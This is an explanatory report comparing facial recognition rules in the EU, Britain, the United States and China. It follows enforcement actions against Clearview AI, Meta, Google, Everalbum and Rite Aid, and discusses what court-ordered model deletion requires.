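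### Searching for people in public

The AI Act bans police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may use it to act against a specific and imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of terrorism. They may also use it to look for a suspect in one of the serious crimes listed in the Act, if the crime carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

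Each member state decides whether to allow the exceptions, in full or in part, and must pass a law with detailed rules before any search can rely on them. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2026) found, based partly on interviews and observation of police work, that forces in a growing number of states use the technique or are considering it. The agency called for a comprehensive legal basis and limits on identifying people at peaceful assemblies.

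The ban does not cover private users. A football club that scans its supporters at the gate has to comply with Article 9 of the GDPR instead. The ban also does not cover police who search recorded footage later. From December 2027, police who search recordings for a particular suspect will generally need authorisation no later than 48 hours after they start. They will not need it to identify an unknown suspect for the first time from facts tied to the offence, which is probably the most common reason for searching recordings.

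### One search for a missing man

Suppose a man of 78 with dementia walks out of a care home at four o'clock on a freezing December afternoon. The police have a recent photograph and want to compare it with live video from three railway stations. Under the AI Act, the search would go as follows:

1. The police check their national law. If it does not allow live searches for missing people, they cannot run one, however urgent the case. If it does, they do not need to suspect a crime.
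2. They confirm that they have assessed the system's effect on fundamental rights and registered it in an EU database. In an emergency they may start before registering it, but must then register without undue delay.
3. They ask a judge or an independent authority for permission to search for this man, at these stations, until midnight. The judge must find the search necessary and proportionate, and keep the time, area and people covered to the minimum.
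4. Because the man could die of cold, they start at five o'clock without waiting for an answer. They must still apply as soon as they can, and by five o'clock the next day at the latest.
5. The system makes a template of every passing face and compares it with the man's. When it raises an alert, an officer goes to look, since no decision with an adverse legal effect may rest on the system's output alone.
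6. If the judge refuses permission, the police stop at once and delete all the data and results, even if the search has already produced a useful lead.
7. They report the search to the data protection authority and the market surveillance authority, which include it in annual reports to the European Commission.

Limiting the search to one target protects passers-by and saves the judge's time. If the software wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million and 60,000 people pass the cameras, a search for one man has about a 6% chance of producing a false alert. If the police added a list of 5,000 wanted people, they could expect about 300 false alerts. They would also need separate authorisation, because most people on the list would have nothing to do with the missing man.

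The search still scans the faces of 60,000 people to find one man. That is easier to defend when he may freeze to death than when the police are looking for a shoplifter, and the Act does not allow them to search for a shoplifter this way.

### Britain's plan and the Croydon pilot

Police in England and Wales use live facial recognition, although no statute specifically covers it. They rely on common law powers and on data protection, human rights and equality law, according to techUK's *Home Office launches consultation on legal framework for police use*. On 4 November 2026, the government published its plan to replace this patchwork of laws.

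In the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the government promises a law requiring police use to be proportionate and led by intelligence, so that officers deploy cameras only where they believe wanted people could be present. A new watchdog would advise on standards and could, in extreme cases, seek a court injunction to stop a force using the technology. Suppliers' systems would have to pass independent tests for bias by age, sex and race. A statutory code would give police detailed rules, and a separate code would cover shops and other businesses that use facial recognition against crime.

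The framework would also cover other public bodies that use the technology for law enforcement or certain kinds of safeguarding, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026). McConvey (2026) reports in *UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement* that immigration officers already have their own rules, which cover watchlists, cooperation with police and accuracy thresholds.

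The government's main evidence comes from Croydon, in south London, where the police tested fixed cameras with live facial recognition between October 2025 and March 2026. The government says the cameras led to 173 arrests, about one a day, and that those arrested included people wanted for rape and kidnap. The Metropolitan Police reported that overall crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the previous year, and that offences linked to violence against women and girls fell by 21%.

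The arrests are good evidence that the cameras can find wanted people. They do not show how many of those people officers would have caught anyway, or how many were later convicted. The announcement also omits how many people were scanned or wrongly stopped, so nobody can weigh the arrests against the intrusion.

The crime figures are weaker evidence, because the Home Office compares recorded crime only with the year before and gives no comparison area. If crime in similar town centres fell by 9% over the same months, the cameras might explain only 1.5 percentage points of Croydon's fall, but they might have prevented more crime than the fall itself if crime rose elsewhere. Police may also have chosen Croydon after an unusually bad year, or put more officers on the street to respond to alerts. A better test would be to switch the cameras on in randomly chosen weeks or towns, and count crime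 in neighbouring areas in case offenders moved there.

The government also cites the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, where police used face recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching orders or notification rules. The other 79 were on a register but apparently not wanted for anything. If the planned law limits cameras to places where "wanted people" might be, it would need to specify whether police can also check people like them.

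The promise of bias testing is also vague. The Home Office calls a new program for searching recorded pictures "without bias", but a useful test would measure the false alarm rate for each demographic group at the settings officers use, with the results published.

William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner for England and Wales, welcomed the plan in the *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). He had seen police forces run live deployments differently and hoped national standards would make them consistent. But he said the plan did not define necessity and proportionality, settle who would judge whether a technology works, or explain how anyone would enforce the business code. He also asked whether the watchdog would have enough money and expertise. The rules will form part of a Police Reform Bill, which the government had not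 laid before Parliament when Webster issued his statement on 17 November.

### Scotland's different approach

The bill will not apply in Scotland, where the government treats live face recognition as "an operational matter for Police Scotland". The force must follow data protection law, the European Convention on Human Rights and a statutory code from the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner. O'Sullivan (2026), in *Scotland in 'perilous position' over police use of facial recognition tech*, reports Webster's warning that this would leave police to decide for themselves what is necessary and proportionate. Webster also doubts that the existing code is the right way to regulate live recognition.

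Police Scotland does not yet use the technology, but it has said it will work towards using it in nightlife areas and to find missing people, among other purposes. A proposed trial in Aberdeen would use software that can recognise faces, but only to search recordings for objects. The Scottish approach has the advantage that ministers do not direct individual police operations, but it is weakened by letting Police Scotland write most of the limits on its own use of the cameras.

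### American limits on public searches

San Francisco barred its police and other city departments from using face recognition in 2019, and Boston followed in 2020. Portland, Oregon, also banned private businesses from using it in places open to the public, such as shops. New Orleans loosened its 2020 ban two years later. A city's ban binds only those the city can regulate, so federal immigration officers can still use Mobile Fortify, their phone app for identifying people, on the streets of San Francisco.

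Washington State has one of the more detailed laws on government use of facial recognition. Since 2021, its agencies have needed a warrant for live identification or persistent tracking, except in an emergency. A court order is enough when they are looking for a missing person. Police there would handle the search for the man with dementia much as they would under the EU rules, although they could rely on the emergency exception.

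The United States has no single federal statute covering every use of face recognition (IANS, *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition*, 2026). Congress has usually regulated privacy by sector, with separate laws for medical records, banks and children's data. General privacy bills stalled in 2022 and 2024, partly because lawmakers disagreed about whether a federal law should override stronger state laws and whether individuals should be able to sue. Both disputes matter for BIPA, because a weaker federal law that overrode it would leave Illinois residents worse off. Congress also has limited power to give orders to state and local police, so it often attaches conditions to their funding.

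Senators Edward Markey and Jeff Merkley and three members of the House, including Pramila Jayapal, reintroduced the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act on 25 September 2026. The bill would stop federal agencies from identifying people by their face, voice or gait until Congress passed a law permitting it. It would also bar the use of federal money for such systems and make certain grants to states and cities conditional on their adopting similar moratoriums.

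The bill would bar courts from admitting information that agencies gathered in breach of its moratorium, and it would let the people affected sue. States could still pass their own rules. IANS lists no Republican sponsors. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

### Who checks, and from when

In the EU, data protection authorities enforce the GDPR, and national authorities remain mainly responsible for AI systems in policing and border control, according to the law firm Cooley. The AI Act's bans already apply, and a company that breaks one can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

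Much of the checking that the Act requires has not started. The Act classes remote biometric identification as "high-risk", so suppliers will have to manage risks, test their training data for bias, keep records and design their systems so that people can oversee them. Two people will normally have to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, though national or EU law can relax this requirement for police. Systems that only verify a claimed identity, such as passport gates, fall outside this category.

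These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the July amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027. According to the preamble to the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. An exception lets developers prepare now by using sensitive data, such as people's ethnic origin, to look for bias where this is strictly necessary.

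The delay will last longer for some products. Orrick explains that the duties apply to a system already on the market in December 2027 only if its maker substantially modifies it later, although systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if unmodified. Cooley adds that a supplier that has lawfully sold one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling identical units, which gives suppliers a reason to release their products before then. A shop could therefore buy an unchanged 2027 system in 2031 without the new duties applying to it.

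In Illinois, much of the enforcement comes from the people whose faces companies scan, because BIPA lets them sue. They can do this even if officials take no interest, but only if they find out about the scan. In Texas, only the attorney general can enforce the law. China relies on registration. An organisation that stores the face data of 100,000 people must file details with the provincial internet regulator within 30 working days, and must assess the risks before it starts. The regulator is part of the state that also runs the largest camera networks, and China's measures do not require police to ask a judge before using facial recognition to search for someone.

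### A bystander seen through smart glasses

Suppose the woman at Whitby walks along the harbour in December 2026 and passes a man wearing smart glasses. His app resembles NameTag, the system that Meta built but did not launch. The app makes a template of her face, compares it with templates of his friends' faces, finds no match and deletes hers.

Britain's data protection law, like the GDPR, exempts individuals engaged in "a purely personal or household activity", which seems to cover recognising one's friends. However, in *Ryneš* (2014) the EU's Court of Justice refused the exemption to a homeowner whose security camera also filmed a public footpath. On that reasoning, the man at Whitby would need a lawful ground for scanning strangers, which would probably mean getting the woman's explicit consent. He could answer that Ryneš's camera was fixed and recorded all day, whereas his app kept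 nothing, but it is uncertain how a court would decide.

The exemption does not protect companies that process personal data for household users. The app's maker may still avoid responsibility if the templates never leave the man's phone, because it can argue that it processes no data. In 2022 an Illinois appeals court accepted a similar argument about face data stored on Apple's phones. Keeping templates on the phone is safer than sending them to a company's servers, but it could leave the woman with nobody to hold responsible.

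Britain's planned law would not close this gap, because it covers only public bodies, and the separate code covers only businesses. If the two met in Berlin, the AI Act's restriction on live identification would not apply, because the man is not a police officer. The Act also exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes from the duties it places on users. The maker of the glasses would probably have to meet the Act's duties for high-risk systems from December 2027, unless it had put the same model on sale before then.

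In Chicago, the woman would have a better claim. BIPA defines a private entity to include "any individual" and has no household exemption, so the man himself might owe her $1,000 for scanning her face without a written release. Texas law would not apply, because he had no commercial purpose. China's privacy law exempts personal and family affairs, much as the European laws do.

He can no longer call his use of the glasses a household activity if he posts her name online or wears them while working as a shop's security guard. If he sends her picture to an open face-search site, the household exemption does not cover the site's operator, which in the EU may also have broken the ban on scraping. She can use any of these rights only if she notices the scan.

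### Whether to ban or regulate

In *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework*, the campaign group Statewatch calls on governments to prohibit face recognition in most cases and allow it only in very specific circumstances. Supporters of a ban point out that a live camera has to scan everyone in view to find the people on a watchlist. They also fear that cameras installed to find murderers will later be used to look for protesters or people with unpaid fines, because adding a name to a watchlist takes almost no effort. A ban is also easier to check, because an inspector only has to establish whether a police van has face recognition software, not whether each of its searches was proportionate.

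The moratorium bill rests on a related argument that police should have to make their case before they use the technology, so it would bar governments from using it until lawmakers approve. Britain has allowed use first. In its *Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026), Big Brother Watch complains that the technology spread through police forces and businesses without specific legislation, and the government is spending £11 million to triple the number of live recognition vans before its bill has reached Parliament. The vans will already be in use when Parliament votes, which makes refusal harder.

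Supporters of regulated use reply that a ban would lose real benefits, such as finding a missing man with dementia before he freezes. In the *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026), Britain's data protection regulator supports police use if it is lawful, proportionate and transparent and has effective safeguards. Gikay (2026), in *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework*, proposes putting the main rules in an act of Parliament and the details in secondary legislation. Ministers could then update the details as the technology changes, but this would also give the government, which wants wider use, more control over them.

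Regulators also have to decide whether police and businesses should meet the same standard. Page argues in *Two Cameras, Two Rules* that they should when they scan people in public places. A shopper cannot easily tell who is scanning her, and a private watchlist can keep her out of every shop in a chain without a court's involvement. The British plan promises consistency but keeps separate codes.

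The main disagreement between campaigners and governments is over whether legal limits on facial recognition will hold once the cameras are in place. Few campaigners object to an emergency search for one missing person, and few governments outside China defend unlimited live searches. Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026) reports that digital rights groups sent the Home Office a list of minimum protections for its new law, so even critics are preparing for regulated use.

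The case for a ban is strongest for face indexes scraped from the web, because the people in them never agreed to be included and nobody can check why a customer is searching. Regulated use is most defensible with a short watchlist, a set time and place, and a judge who can refuse permission. Routine live scanning of town centres lies between the two, and the Croydon figures are too weak to justify it. A government that wants to continue it should have to publish false alerts and run a proper comparison.

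### The rules by jurisdiction

The table gives the position in early December 2026. Entries for Illinois, Texas and Washington cover state law only.

| Jurisdiction | Collecting faces | Making templates | Live searches in public | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Untargeted scraping for face databases banned | Explicit consent or another Article 9 exception; "strictly necessary" for police | Police banned, with three exceptions that need national law and authorisation | Data protection and AI authorities; high-risk duties from 2 December 2027 |
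| England and Wales | General data protection law | As in the EU, plus a condition for preventing or detecting unlawful acts | Allowed under general law; specific law planned | Existing regulators; new watchdog planned |
| Scotland | General data protection law | As in England and Wales | Left to Police Scotland, which does not yet use it | Data protection regulator and Scottish Biometrics Commissioner |
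| United States, federal | No general rule | No general rule | No general rule; moratorium bill pending | Depends on the agency or sector |
| Illinois | Photographs excluded from BIPA | Written release from each person | BIPA's release rule applies to private users, not to police | People scanned, through lawsuits |
| Texas | Online picture is not consent unless the person posted it | Notice and consent for commercial purposes | Same rule for commercial users | Attorney general |
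| Washington State | Consent usually required for face images that can yield a template | Consent usually required from businesses | Warrant for government agencies, with exceptions for emergencies and missing people | Courts, attorney general and private lawsuits |
| China | Signs required; cameras only for public security; algorithm training exempt | Separate consent where consent is the legal ground; alternatives to face checks | Allowed where public security requires it | Internet regulator and police; filing at 100,000 people |

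## How the rules have been enforced

Clearview AI, the American company that sells face search to police, is the best test of these rules because regulators in many countries have ruled on the same mass collection of faces from public web pages. Privacy International's *Clearview and the long arm of the law* recalls that the campaign group and others complained about the company in five jurisdictions in 2021, and that regulators in all five found its conduct illegal. Making the company pay or delete anything has been much harder.

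### European fines and deletion orders

| Regulator | Fine | Order | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, March 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting and delete data on people in Italy | No public sign of payment |
| Britain, May 2022 | £7.55 million | Stop collecting and delete data on UK residents | Under appeal |
| Greece, July 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting and delete data on people in Greece | No public sign of payment |
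| France, October 2022 | €20 million | Stop and delete within two months | No proof of compliance; a further €5.2 million penalty in 2023 |
| Netherlands, September 2024 | €30.5 million | End the violations or pay up to €5.1 million more | Clearview called the decision unenforceable |

The French regulator had threatened a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay, so the extra €5.2 million is for 52 days. Including that penalty, the four EU countries have demanded €95.7 million in total from Clearview. Austria's regulator also found the company's conduct unlawful in 2023 but imposed no fine.

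Clearview says that it has no office or customers in the EU and that the GDPR does not apply to it. It did not object to the Dutch fine in time and so lost the right to appeal. The Dutch regulator then said it would examine whether the company's directors could be personally liable. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers, who could face arrest in Europe if the complaint succeeds. Neither step has produced a publicly known result. The Czech journalist Vlačihová, in *60 miliard tváří*, calls the case a test of Europe's tools for enforcing the GDPR and says it is going badly so far.

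### The British case

Clearview has fought enforcement hardest in Britain. In May 2022 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, fined the company £7,552,800 and ordered it to delete UK residents' data. Clearview appealed the following month to the First-tier Tribunal, which hears challenges to the ICO's decisions.

The Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner v Clearview AI Incorporated* (2025) reports the First-tier Tribunal's findings. Clearview held more than 20 billion images in October 2022 and was adding an estimated 75 million a day. Its own general crawler followed websites' robots.txt files, but the crawlers it hired from contractors did not. British organisations ran 721 searches during a trial between June 2019 and March 2020. By the time of the fine, all of Clearview's customers were police forces, security agencies or their contractors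 outside Britain and the EU, in countries such as the United States, Brazil and Mexico.

In October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal held that the ICO had no power to issue the fine or the order. The tribunal accepted that Clearview's customers used the service to monitor people, probably including some in Britain, and that Clearview's work was related to this monitoring. But it found that Clearview's work for these customers fell outside the GDPR because they were carrying out the work of foreign states.

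The ICO had to ask twice for permission to appeal. The Upper Tribunal heard the case in June 2025, reversed the decision on 6 October, and told the First-tier Tribunal to decide the rest of Clearview's appeal on the basis that the ICO did have jurisdiction. In December, the Upper Tribunal gave Clearview permission to appeal, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025).

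The Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026 and appears not to have published a judgment by early December. More than four years after the fine, the British courts are still deciding whether the ICO had the power to impose it, and no tribunal has ruled on whether Clearview broke the law.

### Whether a face index monitors behaviour

The GDPR covers a company with no office in Europe if its use of data is "related to" monitoring the behaviour of people there. The British version has the same rule. Clearview argues that its technology does not monitor behaviour, as Burt (2026) reports in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*.

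The First-tier Tribunal agreed that the company itself does not monitor behaviour. It reasoned that sorting face templates by similarity reveals nothing about what anyone has done. Search results can reveal behaviour, such as a person's job or associates, but the tribunal held that the customers who use those results do the monitoring.

The Upper Tribunal took a broader view. It held that monitoring can include automatically collecting, sorting and storing personal data so that somebody can later use it to profile people, even if nobody is watching.

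Clearview stores more than faces, which helps the ICO's case. Its crawlers also copy the picture's web address, any text beside it, and the name and description on a social media profile. If police in Brazil searched for the woman at Whitby and Clearview had copied the blog, the result could include the caption, which gives the harbour and the month. The First-tier Tribunal counted where people are and who they associate with as behaviour, so the Brazilian officers would be monitoring her behaviour.

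Clearview also argues that the rule applies only if the company processing the data does the monitoring itself. Both tribunals rejected this. The First-tier Tribunal pointed out that the law refers to "the monitoring" rather than "their monitoring", and that a company could otherwise avoid the law by giving half the work to another firm.

The ICO's argument about the customers' monitoring is easier to defend than the Upper Tribunal's broad definition. Clearview built its index so that investigators could find out about people, and it has no other use. A definition that covers passive storage could extend to many foreign companies whose data somebody might later use for profiling, although it applies only if the data is stored with a view to such use. The choice of argument also affects the rest of the case. Privacy International told the court that the appeal must fail if Clearview itself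 monitors behaviour, because the company claims no exemption for its own activities (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). If only the customers do, the court must decide whether working for foreign police exempts Clearview.

### Work for foreign police

Clearview's lawyer, Anya Proops, relied on comity, the respect that states owe to one another's authority. She argued that Britain cannot tell Brazilian police how to investigate crime, and that regulating their supplier would do so by "the back door". She added that courts do not normally read a law as covering foreigners against whom it could not be enforced. She also argued that applying the whole GDPR to a company because of a trivial amount of activity would be disproportionate.

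The ICO accepted that the activities of foreign states are outside the GDPR, but argued that Clearview is a private company whose own processing is covered. Privacy International, which intervened in the case, argued instead that the exclusion in the GDPR covers only matters that EU member states have kept under their own control, such as national security. On its reading, international law protects foreign governments separately, and that protection does not extend to a private supplier.

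The Upper Tribunal adopted Privacy International's reading. It answered the point about foreigners by noting that the GDPR expressly applies to some companies outside Europe. It said proportionality could matter later, when the First-tier Tribunal reviews the fine itself.

Tom West of Privacy International warned, in the group's *Tribunal Confirms Clearview AI Bound by GDPR*, that police could otherwise "outsource intrusive processing activities" to companies outside the law. The warning is persuasive because Clearview's reading would leave British people with no GDPR rights against a private company that holds templates of their faces, as long as it chose its customers carefully. Clearview's best reply is that deletion would affect foreign policing, since a detective in Mexico could no longer use the index to identify a British suspect. But the order would not bind foreign police, who could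 still gather evidence in other ways.

Even if the ICO won, it would not collect its fine from Clearview. Clearview's assets are in the United States, where most states have adopted a model law on enforcing foreign judgments that excludes fines and penalties.

### A settlement paid in shares

American claimants do not face that obstacle. After *The New York Times* exposed Clearview in January 2020, people across the country sued the company, and a federal court in Chicago combined the cases. Illinois residents had the strongest claims, because the state's biometric privacy law, BIPA, sets damages of $1,000 or $5,000 per violation.

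If a million Illinois residents each won $1,000 from Clearview, the company would owe $1 billion, more than four times its estimated value of $225 million in January 2024. The mediator, a retired judge, said that Clearview could not pay a judgment even in the tens of millions of dollars.

The two sides therefore agreed to give the class the equivalent of a 23% stake in the company, worth about $51.75 million at that valuation. The class would be paid if Clearview went public, merged or was sold. Alternatively, a court-appointed official could sell the stake or demand 17% of Clearview's revenue since the settlement's approval, with a deadline of September 2027. The agreement placed no new limits on Clearview's business.

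Each claimant in Illinois would receive ten shares of the fund, each claimant in California, New York or Virginia five, and everyone else one. If 100,000 people claimed in Illinois, 200,000 in the other three states and 700,000 elsewhere, a fund of $51.75 million would give each claimant about $192, $96 or $19 respectively, before legal fees. An equal split would give everyone about $52.

The district court approved the settlement in March 2025 over the objections of 22 states and the District of Columbia, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI faces more legal uncertainty in UK and US*. Two class members from outside the four favoured states appealed. Public Citizen, the advocacy group that brought their appeal, argued that the deal made people endorse the activity they were suing over, because they would gain more if Clearview grew.

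On 13 July 2026 a federal appeals court cancelled the approval for a different reason. The Seventh Circuit's *In re Clearview AI* (2026) explains that everyone who had agreed to the deal on the class's behalf belonged to one of the favoured state groups. They had an interest in a larger share for their own states, which would leave less for everyone else. The judges said they could not tell whether the ratios were wrong, because nobody had negotiated solely for the people who would receive one share. An equal split would have been unfair, given the strength of the Illinois claims.

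The judges also noticed that all eight original representatives had refused to agree to the settlement, and that the lead lawyers had replaced them with four others. The court called this a potential "red flag" and told the district court to look into it if the parties reach another deal.

The court rejected the objectors' other main arguments. It said an uncertain stake in Clearview could be fair when the likely alternative was bankruptcy. It also said the settlement did not need an order to change Clearview's business, because a separate settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) already restricted it and the nationwide claims were speculative. A new settlement could offer shares again if the nationwide group had its own representatives and lawyers. The district court would also have to examine Clearview's finances directly, which it had not done.

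For now the class has received nothing. Vermont filed its own lawsuit in April 2025, which could bar Clearview from operating in the state.

### Texas, Meta and Google

Texas obtained much larger sums from companies that could afford them. In July 2024 Meta agreed to pay the state $1.4 billion over five years to settle a claim that Facebook had made templates of people's faces without consent to suggest photo tags. The total is about three days of Meta's 2024 revenue. The company admitted no wrongdoing.

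Facebook announced in November 2021 that it would close the tagging system and delete the templates of more than a billion people. Texas sued three months later, so its settlement did not cause the closure. An earlier lawsuit under BIPA is a more likely cause. Facebook settled it for $650 million, and a court approved the deal nine months before the announcement. Facebook itself cited public concern and uncertain regulation. Illinois users who filed claims received roughly $400 each, while the Texas money went to the state. Despite both settlements, Meta later built NameTag, the face recognition system for its smart glasses.

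Google agreed in May 2025 to pay Texas $1.375 billion to settle claims about face and voice data, location tracking and private browsing. Because the sum covered all these claims, nobody can tell how much of it was for face data. Google admitted no wrongdoing and said it had changed the policies concerned long before.

### Orders to delete models

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, has ordered companies to delete models as well as data. One was Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever that grouped users' pictures by face. According to the FTC, the company told users that face recognition would be off unless they turned it on, but it was on by default for most of them. Everalbum also used faces from users' photographs to train recognition software that it sold to businesses, and kept the photographs of people who had closed their accounts.

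An order that became final in May 2021 required Everalbum to delete the photographs from closed accounts, the face templates of users who had not expressly agreed to them, and every model it had developed even partly with users' photographs. The company paid no fine. It had already closed its app, Ever, and renamed itself Paravision. It kept selling face recognition, using a newer model that it said it had trained without Ever users' data.

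Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, used face recognition in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020 to look for suspected shoplifters. The FTC said the system produced thousands of false matches, more often in areas with many Black or Asian residents, and that staff searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. In December 2023 Rite Aid agreed not to use face recognition for surveillance for five years, to delete the pictures and any models derived from them, and to tell outside companies to delete what they had received. Rite Aid disputed the allegations and said it had stopped using the system years before. It closed its last shops in 2025, while the ban was still in force.

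### What deletion requires

To delete a model, a company first needs records of which pictures it used to train each model. It must also find every model that developers fine-tuned from the original or trained on its outputs, since the training data influenced those too. It must erase the weights, including copies saved during training and in backups, and have customers remove any installed copies. If it wants to stay in business, it must train a replacement on other pictures.

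Deleting a face search company's network also makes its stored templates useless. The First-tier Tribunal found that Clearview's templates work only with its own system. But a company that keeps the photographs can make new templates with a new network, so an effective order has to cover the network, the templates and the photographs.

The FTC checked Everalbum's compliance mainly by requiring a written statement under penalty of perjury. Its orders usually last 20 years and let it demand records, interview staff and seek penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. These orders set clear duties and deter cheating, but nobody can prove that a deleted file has no surviving copy. An inspector could compare a customer's software with a fingerprint of the old weights, but this would miss a slightly altered model. An inspector could also use membership inference to test whether a replacement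 model learned from the forbidden pictures, though this gives only statistical evidence.

The European orders against Clearview are also hard to carry out because each covers people in one country, and a photograph rarely shows where its subject lives. Clearview estimated in January 2022 that only 2% of its images had location tags. After its settlement with the ACLU, it blocked pictures tagged in Illinois and stopped making templates from pictures hosted on servers in the state or at web addresses containing words such as "Chicago". Those filters would exclude a picture of a British tourist in Chicago but miss one of a Chicago resident in Whitby. To delete all British residents from its database, Clearview would need either much cruder filters, which would also remove many other people, or a photograph of each resident to search with. According to Burt, Clearview told the Court of Appeal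 that a deletion order could end its business. That may be true, but the company created the problem by collecting faces without recording whose they were.

### Which measures changed conduct

The ACLU's lawsuit changed Clearview's business more than all the European fines did. The 2022 settlement permanently barred the company from giving private customers anywhere in the United States access to its database, except in compliance with BIPA. It also barred sales to Illinois police for five years, a restriction due to end in May 2027. An American court can punish Clearview if it breaks these terms. According to the Seventh Circuit, Clearview has also extended its opt-out program to other states, or stopped doing business in them, when new biometric laws required it.

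The settlement did not restrict Clearview's main market. Kimery (2026) reports in *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* that the Bureau of Indian Affairs, a federal agency, sought six accounts for missing-person investigations. In July, Clearview AI (2026) announced progress towards federal security approval for its government cloud service.

Damages per person are a strong threat to a company like Meta, which can pay them and has a lot to lose. They work less well against a small company, because the claims can exceed the company's value and leave the victims' compensation dependent on its success. Deletion orders and bans can work against companies with little money. But Everalbum and Rite Aid had both stopped the practices at issue before the FTC acted, so these orders mainly prevented them from keeping the benefits or starting again. Whether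 the orders deterred other companies is unknown.

Clearview's trial in Britain ended in March 2020, four months before the ICO opened its investigation and two years before the fine. Bad publicity is therefore a more plausible explanation for the company's departure than action by European regulators.

Regulators have had more success with Clearview's customers than with Clearview itself, because the customers cannot ignore them. In 2021 Sweden's data protection authority fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor, about €250,000, because officers had used Clearview without authorisation. Such fines can stop a country's police from using Clearview, but they do not remove its residents' pictures from the company's index. Police elsewhere, in Texas for example, can still search for anyone whose picture is in it.

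Even unpaid, the fines could make a sale of Clearview less likely, and a sale was one of the ways the American class was supposed to be paid. EU regulators' demands alone come to nearly half of the company's estimated value in 2024, and a buyer with offices in Europe would have to consider whether regulators could collect the money from it.
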